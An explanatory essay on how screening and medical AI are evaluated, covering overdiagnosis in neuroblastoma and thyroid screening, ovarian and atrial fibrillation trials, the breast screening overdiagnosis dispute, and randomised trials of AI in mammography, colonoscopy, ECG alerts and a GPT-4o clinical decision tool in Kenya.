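Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, seemed ideal for screening. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that about 90% of children with symptoms have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and that doctors cure about 90% of those they diagnose before 18 months of age. The Japanese city of Kyoto began testing six-month-old babies in 1973, and *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among patients there rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. Japan extended the programme nationwide in the 1980s. In 1997 it tested 1.04 million babies, 87% of the country's infants, according to *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*.

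Researchers in Quebec and Germany then compared regions that offered screening with regions that did not. Quebec tested babies at three weeks and six months between 1989 and 1994. Doctors diagnosed 118 cases but would have expected about 55. Six of Germany's 16 states offered the test to one-year-olds, and diagnoses there also doubled.

Neuroblastoma deaths did not fall with screening in Quebec or Germany. In Quebec, 4.8 children per 100,000 died of the disease by age nine, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in the unscreened regions. In Germany, the death rates were 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screened states and 3.8 in the others.

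The regions were not randomised, and neuroblastoma kills so few children that the studies could have missed a modest benefit. But if screening had caught dangerous tumours early, fewer children should have developed advanced disease later, and neither study found such a drop. Woods explains that most of the tumours found by screening would have disappeared on their own or responded to mild treatment. The deadly ones often didn't produce the chemicals screening tested for, grew too fast for screening to catch, or resisted treatment even when small.

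Screening harmed some of the children who gained nothing from it. The German study *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (2002) estimated that screening overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000, about twice the number who died of the disease. Science News' *No benefit from screening* reports that 3 of the 149 German children whose tumours were found by screening died from complications of treatment. Japan's government halted its screening programme in 2003, although studies there had produced conflicting results on whether screening worked (*Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*).

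Thyroid cancer in South Korea followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. The national cancer screening programme launched in 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but many people also had cheap ultrasound scans of the neck. By 2011, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening* reports that the share of tumours smaller than a centimetre rose from 6% in 1962 to 43% in 2009.

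*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 as concern about overdiagnosis spread. The death rate stayed flat. People were not randomly assigned to have scans, so better treatment or some other change could have hidden an effect on deaths. But *A decade of thyroidology* describes research showing that regions with more screening also had more diagnoses, which makes it unlikely that the disease itself had become so much more common.

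People with high incomes had more thyroid scans, diagnoses and complications from surgery, while people with low incomes were more likely to die of thyroid cancer. People with low incomes also died more often from lung cancer and stroke, which thyroid scans could not have prevented, so the difference in thyroid cancer deaths does not show that scans saved lives.

A later study raises the possibility that the decline in scanning went too far. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that mortality was lowest in 2013 and rose significantly until 2018, and it calls for research into whether doctors had overlooked high-risk patients. That possibility is worth investigating, but the comparison has to use deaths in the whole population, because deaths per diagnosed patient would rise anyway once doctors stopped diagnosing so many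 harmless tumours.

### Earlier diagnosis of cancers that still killed

Screening can fail without causing overdiagnosis. UKCTOCS, a British trial of screening for ovarian cancer, randomised about 200,000 women aged 50 to 74. A quarter had a yearly blood test, followed by an ultrasound if the result was worrying. Another quarter had a yearly ultrasound, and half had no screening. Screening ended in 2011. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, report what had happened by 2020, after a median of 16 years. Converted to rates per 100,000 women, the results for the blood test were:

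| | Blood test, then ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|
| All ovarian and tubal cancers | 1,031 | 1,003 |
| Stage I (earliest) | 306 | 209 |
| Stage II | 83 | 72 |
| Stage III | 478 | 503 |
| Stage IV (most advanced) | 154 | 205 |
| Deaths from these cancers | 585 | 611 |

Screening found 47% more cancers at stage I and reduced the number that reached stage IV by 25%. The total number of cancers hardly changed, so overdiagnosis can't explain why deaths did not fall significantly. Ultrasound alone did not change the stage at which doctors found cancers or significantly reduce deaths.

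One explanation is that stage III cancers caused most of the deaths, and their number barely changed. Another is that many of the cancers found early were too aggressive for early treatment to cure. In the blood-test group, 15% of women with stage I cancer died of it, compared with 9% in the unscreened group. If the cancers that screening caught early had been like other early cancers, those rates should have been similar.

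*Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) covers the most common and most aggressive type of ovarian cancer in the trial. Surgeons removed all visible cancer in 46% of the women with this type in the blood-test group and 30% of those in the unscreened group. An estimated 21% and 14% of these women, respectively, were alive 18 years after joining the trial. Lead time did not inflate these survival figures because they were measured from randomisation rather than diagnosis.

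Some women may therefore have benefited. But the blood-test group had only about 13 fewer deaths than expected from the unscreened group's death rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's results are compatible with anything from a 17% reduction in deaths to a 10% increase. Stage at diagnosis is a surrogate outcome, like tumour size in the mammogram case, and the 2023 analysis concludes that trials of ovarian screening should not currently use surrogates in place of deaths.

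### More treatment, and too few strokes to judge

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulant drugs greatly reduce the risk of stroke in patients diagnosed in the usual way. Many people have the condition without symptoms, so finding them might prevent strokes.

The Danish LOOP trial tested this idea in 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter received a small monitor under the skin that recorded their heart rhythm continuously, usually for about three years. If it detected an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes, the researchers recommended an anticoagulant. Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, report the results after a median of just over five years:

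| | Implanted monitor (1,501 people) | Usual care (4,503 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 477 (31.8%) | 550 (12.2%) |
| Anticoagulant started | 445 (29.7%) | 591 (13.1%) |
| Stroke or clot in another artery | 67 (4.5%) | 251 (5.6%) |
| Major bleeding | 65 (4.3%) | 156 (3.5%) |
| Death from any cause | 168 (11.2%) | 507 (11.3%) |

People with a monitor had about 11 fewer strokes or clots and 9 more major bleeds per 1,000 people than those under usual care. Either difference could be due to chance.

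Doctors and patients acted on these results, unlike the surgeons who ignored PET scans. More than 90% of the people whose monitors detected atrial fibrillation started an anticoagulant. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that the brief episodes a continuous monitor picks up may be less dangerous than the longer ones doctors find in ordinary practice. If so, many people took a drug that can cause bleeding for a condition that put them at little risk. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that few of the strokes in the trial came from clots that formed in the heart, so even perfect detection could have prevented only a small share.

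However, LOOP was too small to show that monitoring doesn't work. The researchers had planned for a 35% reduction in strokes and expected doctors to find atrial fibrillation in only 3% of the usual-care group, but the actual figure was 12%. By the standard formula, a two-arm trial would need about 6,200 people in each arm to reliably detect a fall from 5.6% to 4.5%. If the difference is real, 62 people would need a monitor to prevent one stroke or clot over six years, which many patients might consider worthwhile.

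STROKESTOP, a larger Swedish trial, gives some support to screening. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) reports that the trial randomised 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to an invitation for screening or no invitation. About half of those invited accepted, and they recorded their heart rhythm with a hand-held device twice a day for two weeks. The invited group had 4% fewer strokes, clots, deaths and hospital stays for bleeding combined, a result of borderline statistical significance. Brief recordings are more likely to catch people with frequent atrial fibrillation, who may benefit more from treatment. But the trial also offered anticoagulants to people who already knew they had the condition and weren't taking them, so better detection may not account for the whole benefit.

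Later research has not settled the question. American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) describes a British trial that mailed heart-monitoring patches to older people and modestly increased diagnoses and anticoagulant use, both process measures. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* notes that LOOP can't show that anticoagulants are useless for everyone with brief episodes, because it did not compare people with different amounts of atrial fibrillation.

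### When earlier detection does save lives

Some screening programmes, such as low-dose CT for lung cancer, do reduce deaths. In their 2021 report, Menon and colleagues attribute much of the reduction in lung and bowel cancer deaths under screening to a fall in stage IV cancers, which are much deadlier than earlier ones. They contrast this with four early trials of lung screening, which found more early cancers and more cancers overall, but no fewer late ones. Deaths did not fall in those trials, probably because many of the extra cancers were harmless.

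In an analysis of breast screening trials, screening that cut the number of stage III and IV cancers by less than 10% did not reduce deaths from breast cancer. Where screening cut these cancers by 20% or more, deaths fell by 28% on average. This suggests that a fall in advanced cancers is a better early sign of benefit than a rise in early ones. But screening in the ovarian trial cut stage IV cancers by a quarter without a clear effect on deaths, so counting advanced cancers is not a substitute for counting deaths.

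### The dispute over breast screening

A screening programme can save some people and overdiagnose others, so it matters how often each happens. Ideally, researchers would randomise women to regular breast screening or none, follow everyone until death, and count the cancers in each group. Any lasting excess in the screened group would be overdiagnosis. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* notes that no trial has met these conditions. Researchers have instead compared the number of cancers after screening began with the number expected without it, and their estimates of overdiagnosis range from under 5% to around 50%.

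Most of the disagreement is about lead time. When screening starts, diagnoses rise partly because doctors find cancers that would otherwise have appeared a few years later, and these are not overdiagnosed. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* corrected for this in northern and central Italy. For each year, the researchers subtracted the cancers screening had found and added back those they estimated would have caused symptoms that year. The excess fell from 36.2% to 4.6%.

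Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, object that correcting for lead time can remove the overdiagnosis it is supposed to help measure. Suppose screening finds 100 cancers, of which 80 would have caused symptoms after an average of 2.5 years and 20 never would. If researchers treat those 20 as cancers that would have appeared after 20 years, the average lead time rises from 2.5 to six years. A correction based on six years would then wrongly count many of the overdiagnosed cases as early diagnoses.

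*Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, the paper they were criticizing, had reduced a Swedish excess of 69% to 39% by adjusting for lead time and greater use of hormone replacement therapy. It did not attribute all of the remaining 39% to overdiagnosis. It argued that other factors probably explained much of the original excess, and that diagnoses had fallen sharply after the first round of screening and then risen again, which is hard to explain by overdiagnosis.

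Reviews of the evidence also disagree. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* cites one that considered overdiagnosis estimates between −4% and 21% the most reliable, and another that estimated 35% for invasive cancers. An excess of 35% would mean that about a quarter of the women with a diagnosis (35 of every 135) did not need one. Gøtzsche and colleagues are right that a lead time estimated from overdiagnosed cases is too long, but leaving lead time out would count early diagnoses as harmful. The true figure therefore probably lies between the uncorrected estimates and the most heavily corrected ones, a wide range.

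Researchers who randomise women to AI-supported mammography could compare deaths from breast cancer without settling this dispute. If they only count the extra cancers the AI finds, they can't tell how many of the women with those cancers it helped.

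## Randomised trials of AI that reads images and heart traces

Long before modern AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. It spread through American clinics because it found cancers that radiologists had missed, but large observational studies later found no benefit in everyday use. Fenton and colleagues (2007) linked it to more false alarms and biopsies without a clear gain in cancers detected, and Lehman and colleagues (2015) found that radiologists were no more accurate with it than without it. Neither study was randomised, so differences between clinics could have hidden a benefit.

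Researchers have since tested newer AI in randomised trials, but most of these trials count what the AI finds, not what happens to patients.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest so far of AI in cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in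 fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening has cleared a woman and before her next screening is due. The researchers followed the women for two years:

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
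| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI saves so much reading that it would be useful even if it found no more cancers than two radiologists do, so the researchers designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. They decided beforehand that the trial had to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed.

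ecancer reports that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, but the trial does not establish any reduction. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take more than half a million women in each group. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). These differences would matter a great deal to patients if they were real, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

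The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms without a large increase in missed cancers. This may not hold everywhere, because the trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, head of a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more cancers.

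### What interval cancers can and can't show

Interval cancers are closer to a patient-important outcome than cancers found at screening. They are usually found because a woman has symptoms, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original mammogram. Overdiagnosis can't improve the result either, because an AI that found only extra harmless tumours would detect more cancers without reducing the number of interval cancers.

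The interval cancer rate is still a surrogate outcome, because doctors cure many women with interval cancers, and some women die of cancers that screening found. The ovarian screening trial showed that finding cancers earlier doesn't always reduce deaths.

The rise in sensitivity is less informative than it looks, because every extra cancer found raises it, whether or not that cancer would ever have caused harm. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement.

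Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after the two years of follow-up. Others may be overdiagnosed, and one round of screening can't show how many.

Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. This does not show that the AI avoided overdiagnosis. Only 7 interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the other group were not invasive, so screening was probably already finding nearly all the in-situ cancers that doctors diagnosed. Sensitivity for these cancers could therefore hardly have risen, however many more the AI found.

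Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that further studies should follow the same women through later rounds of screening. What those rounds can show about overdiagnosis depends on how radiologists read the mammograms:

- If neither group has AI, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find, and the totals should converge. A lasting excess would suggest overdiagnosis.
- If only the original AI group has AI, it will keep finding cancers earlier and stay ahead. An excess that kept growing would be more worrying than one that stayed the same.
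- If both groups have AI, the comparison group may have its own harmless tumours found. The excess could then disappear even if overdiagnosis was common.

### More polyps, many of them tiny

Researchers have run far more trials of AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible polyps on the video so the doctor can inspect and remove them. It mainly looks for adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

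*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 analysis of 44 randomised trials. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. In trials that examined patients twice in a row to see what the first examination had missed, AI cut the share of missed adenomas from 35.3% to 16.1%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and also found that several systems increased detection.

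*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that many of the extra adenomas were tiny. The effect on advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was smaller or inconsistent. Finding more adenomas would still be a clear success if pathologists' findings were the reference label.

AI may also add little when doctors are already good at finding polyps. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan. AI clearly improved detection only in an exploratory analysis of people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Most of that gain came from tiny adenomas, and the gain would mean more frequent follow-up under American guidelines.

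In a colonoscopy trial of 1,399 people, described in *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, doctors found adenomas in 54.7% of patients with AI and 53.9% without it. They found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of the AI group and 7.6% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. AI helped them find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous (9.0% against 6.0%), but not when the doctor had done at least 10,000 colonoscopies.

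Guideline panels disagree about whether to use these systems. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommends them, after 13 of 19 panel members voted in favour. It expects a small reduction in bowel cancer and deaths, along with more overdiagnosed polyps and more follow-up colonoscopies. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation because the evidence about cancer and deaths is so uncertain. The BMJ's *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025) advises against routine use.

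The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the American association and the BMJ's guideline project collaborated on the evidence review. Their panels therefore had the same data, but disagreed about how to weigh a small, uncertain reduction in cancer against extra procedures. A trial that counted cancers would give the panels better evidence, but it would have to follow a very large number of people for years.

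### Alerts for weak hearts

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. AI can use it to look for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors usually confirm this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 358 clinicians and 22,641 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. If the AI flagged a patient in the intervention group, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram (*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*). Clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of the intervention group and 1.6% of the comparison group. Among patients with a positive AI result,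 49.6% of the intervention group and 38.1% of the comparison group had an echocardiogram.

The trial did not show whether the extra diagnoses helped patients, and a trial large enough to show that might be impossible to run. The alerts led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If 5% of all patients would otherwise die during follow-up, and diagnosis and treatment lowered the risk of death for those five by five percentage points, the overall death rate would fall by only 0.025 points. A trial would need about 12 million people per arm to detect that reliably.

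A Taiwanese trial of 13,631 hospital patients tested a similar alert. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, report that doctors newly diagnosed low ejection fraction about 50% more often with AI. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 17.1% of the AI group and 17.3% of the comparison group had an echocardiogram, so the alerts may have helped doctors choose the right patients to scan without scanning more of them. After 30 days, 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the comparison group had died, but 30 days is probably too soon to see any benefit from treatment.

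Some trials did not even show a clear increase in diagnoses. Ong and colleagues report that introducing AI stethoscopes into routine care did not increase heart failure diagnoses in a British trial covering 1.55 million patients. In an English trial, researchers used AI to choose patients for atrial fibrillation tests. Among high-risk people, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm problem in 5.6% of the intervention group and 4.9% of the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

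Hadida Barzilai and colleagues nevertheless list the English trial among the benefits of AI, because the figure was 9.4% among people who had the tests. This comparison is unfair because it leaves out part of a randomised group, as the infertility trial did by counting only women who had surgery.

### Alerts that reduced deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 15,965 patients at two Taiwanese hospitals, with death as the main outcome. Writing about the trial in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol (2024) counted 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI and found none with death as the main outcome. An AI system used each patient's ECG to estimate the risk of death, and it warned physicians about high-risk patients in the intervention group. The threshold for a warning was high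 for the general population, but about a tenth of emergency and hospital patients exceeded it.

| | Alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Died within 90 days, high-risk patients | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| Died of heart disease, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% |

If a tenth of patients are at high risk and their death rate falls by seven percentage points, the overall rate should fall by about 0.7 points, as it did. The trial could detect this because so many high-risk patients died within 90 days. An effect on deaths would be harder to detect with an alert for weak hearts, which affects a few people whose deaths may be years away.

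Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for the benefit is not fully understood. High-risk patients in the alert group had more echocardiograms and more often went into intensive care. But heart disease accounts for only 2.2 points of the seven-point fall in deaths, so most of the deaths prevented would have had other causes, which an ECG alert would not obviously help doctors treat. The alerts may have led doctors to watch very sick patients more closely, whatever their illness.

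Chance could also explain part of the result, since the confidence interval for the reduction in deaths across all patients runs from 1% to 30%. Many of the researchers may benefit financially if other hospitals use the software. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the researchers randomised individual patients, not physicians. Any contamination between the groups would therefore have made the benefit look smaller. The result is strong enough to justify repeating the trial in other hospitals, preferably with independent researchers.

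### From detection to death

The table below arranges the trials by how close their results come to what patients care about. The figure with AI comes first in each pair:

| Type of outcome | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Colonoscopy, 44 trials combined | Adenomas found in 44.7% v 36.7% |
| Detection | Colonoscopy, 1,356 people in Taiwan | No clear overall gain in adenomas found |
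| Detection | Colonoscopy, 1,399 people | Adenomas found in 54.7% v 53.9%; no clear difference |
| Diagnosis | ECG alerts for weak hearts, US | 2.1% v 1.6% |
| Diagnosis | AI stethoscopes, UK | No clear difference in heart failure diagnoses |
| Diagnosis | Selection for atrial fibrillation tests, England | 5.6% v 4.9%; no clear difference |
| Treatment | ECG alerts for atrial fibrillation, Taiwan | More new prescriptions for anticoagulants |
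| Treatment | ECG alerts for heart attacks, Taiwan | Blocked artery reopened after 82 v 96 minutes |
| Surrogate | MASAI | Interval cancers 1.55 v 1.76 per 1,000; no clear difference |
| Illness or vascular death | Decision support after a stroke, China | About 26% lower rate of new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths |
| Death | ECG alerts for weak hearts, Taiwan | 4.3% v 4.5%; no clear difference |
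| Death | ECG alerts for risk of death, Taiwan | 3.6% v 4.3% |

The Chinese trial, published in 2026, followed 21,603 patients for three months. Its result is encouraging, but the system supported doctors' decisions about stroke care, so the benefit may not have come only from reading scans more accurately. Ong and colleagues combined this trial with two trials of AI that analyses CT scans of the heart's arteries. Overall, heart attacks, deaths and other major events were 26% less common with AI, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out any one trial.

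Ong and colleagues found 31 randomised trials of AI in heart and stroke care. Twenty-two showed a significant benefit on their main measure, but only three used what the review calls a hard clinical outcome. These were the Chinese stroke trial, Lin and colleagues' trial, and a trial that measured whether atrial fibrillation came back after an AI-guided procedure. All three found a benefit, which is promising, but three trials are too few to estimate how often AI helps patients, especially since researchers may publish successful trials sooner.

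The AI trials' success rate of 22 out of 31 isn't directly comparable with the 12 out of 103 that El Dib and colleagues found for ordinary tests, because they counted only patient-important outcomes, while most of the AI trials measured something easier to change. For example, all six AI trials that measured how long a procedure or treatment took found that AI saved time.

Reviews that cover other areas of medicine need the same careful reading. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, classed 40 of 54 randomised trials as positive, but they counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, separated the two. Two of the ten AI studies they reviewed were trials that measured outcomes important to patients,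 one in childhood asthma and one in muscle and joint pain. Neither found that AI helped patients, and one measure of physical function in the pain trial favoured usual care.

Researchers have rarely asked patients whether AI made them feel better. They did not ask this in any of the 11 heart trials that Hadida Barzilai and colleagues reviewed. One trial in the larger review by Ong and colleagues tested automated phone calls to people with atrial fibrillation. Its main measure was quality of life, which did not clearly improve.

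## Language models in clinics, judged by experts and by patient outcomes

Language models can comment on almost any patient, which makes them harder to evaluate than software that looks for one disease. No biopsy or scan can show whether a clinician handled a cough, a rash and a sore back well, so researchers usually ask physicians to read the records and rate the care. In Kenya, researchers have judged the same tool by both physicians' ratings and patient outcomes, and only the ratings clearly favoured the AI.

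### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic patient record. When the clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice, or red for a serious concern. Clinical officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore the advice.

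*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits on five-point scales, where a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit to ask whether they felt better.

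The second study is the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm from causes such as a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether each reported event was a treatment failure related to the original illness, and a third member decided if they could not agree. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. The outcome still depended partly on expert judgement, but the experts were judging what had happened to the patient.

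The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The table shows both kinds of result, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Physicians' ratings of the records | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI (7% to 24%); 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without; no clear difference |
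| 2026 trial | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times for treatment (1.25 to 2.34) | Treatment failure: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

The trial's raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. There were 102 treatment failures in the AI group and 94 in the comparison group, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The likely reason is that the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

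WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) misleadingly reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures". The number of failures did not fall, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely but are consistent with a small benefit or none.

### Too few failures, and too little time

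The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that comments on a clinician's notes. Confirming a 23% reduction would take about 39,000 patients, by the standard formula and the trial's own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that about 139,000 would be needed. He may have been referring to hospital admissions and deaths, for which the trial's report also gives a required sample of more than 100,000. Only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were hospitalized.

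Failures were rare partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI, but only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered the phone said they were not feeling better. So most of the errors can't have kept patients ill for more than a week, unless the patients who didn't answer were much sicker, which is possible because only 39% gave an answer.

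Some errors cause harm only after a trial's follow-up ends. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but an AI alert told her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says that without the alert, she would have sent him home. If his cold had cleared up within two weeks, a trial like this one would probably have counted the visit as a success.

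Two deaths in the 2025 study also suggest that the tool could prevent rare disasters. In the comparison group, the software ran with its output hidden from clinicians, so the researchers could check what it would have told them. It had raised several red alerts there about a young adult with chest pain who later died. In the AI group, it raised red alerts about a baby with low oxygen who also died, but the clinician may never have seen them because of early display problems. Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. However, about 40% of visits in the comparison group ended with a hidden red alert, so a red alert before a death is weak evidence that acting on it would have saved the patient.

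### Advice that clinicians did not follow

Clinicians can also lose the benefit of good advice by ignoring it, as the surgeons did with PET scans. In the trial, the physician panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72%.

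Penda had tried to change this during the 2025 study. After a first month in which clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, it coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group. Treatment errors were 4% less common with AI in the first month, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 13% less common afterwards. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the tool's effect when clinicians were free to ignore it. Stronger encouragement might have produced a larger effect.

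Clinicians who had used the AI before may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The 2025 study took place in the same network of clinics and ended four days before the trial began. During that study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes without being told. If some of these clinicians were in the trial's comparison group, their patients may have benefited too.

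Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern, because the physicians still rated the AI group's records much higher. Either the care improved in ways that made little difference within 14 days, or the records improved more than the care.

### Better care or better records

A physician reading a record can't tell whether the clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, and by the end of the 2025 study the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. That drop probably reflects both better questions and better note-keeping.

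Ratings by other language models raise the same doubt. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a rater, its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, whereas physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. They suggest that this could be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had revised their notes until they passed one OpenAI model's checks, so another OpenAI model might well rate those notes more favourably.

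The physicians often disagreed about individual records. Agreement between two physicians on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This disagreement doesn't explain the AI group's advantage, because the physicians didn't know which records came from that group, and random disagreement would tend to hide a difference. But a shared preference for fuller notes would consistently favour the AI group.

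The trial offers a partial check, because it also measured what clinicians did about particular conditions:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who were prescribed antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
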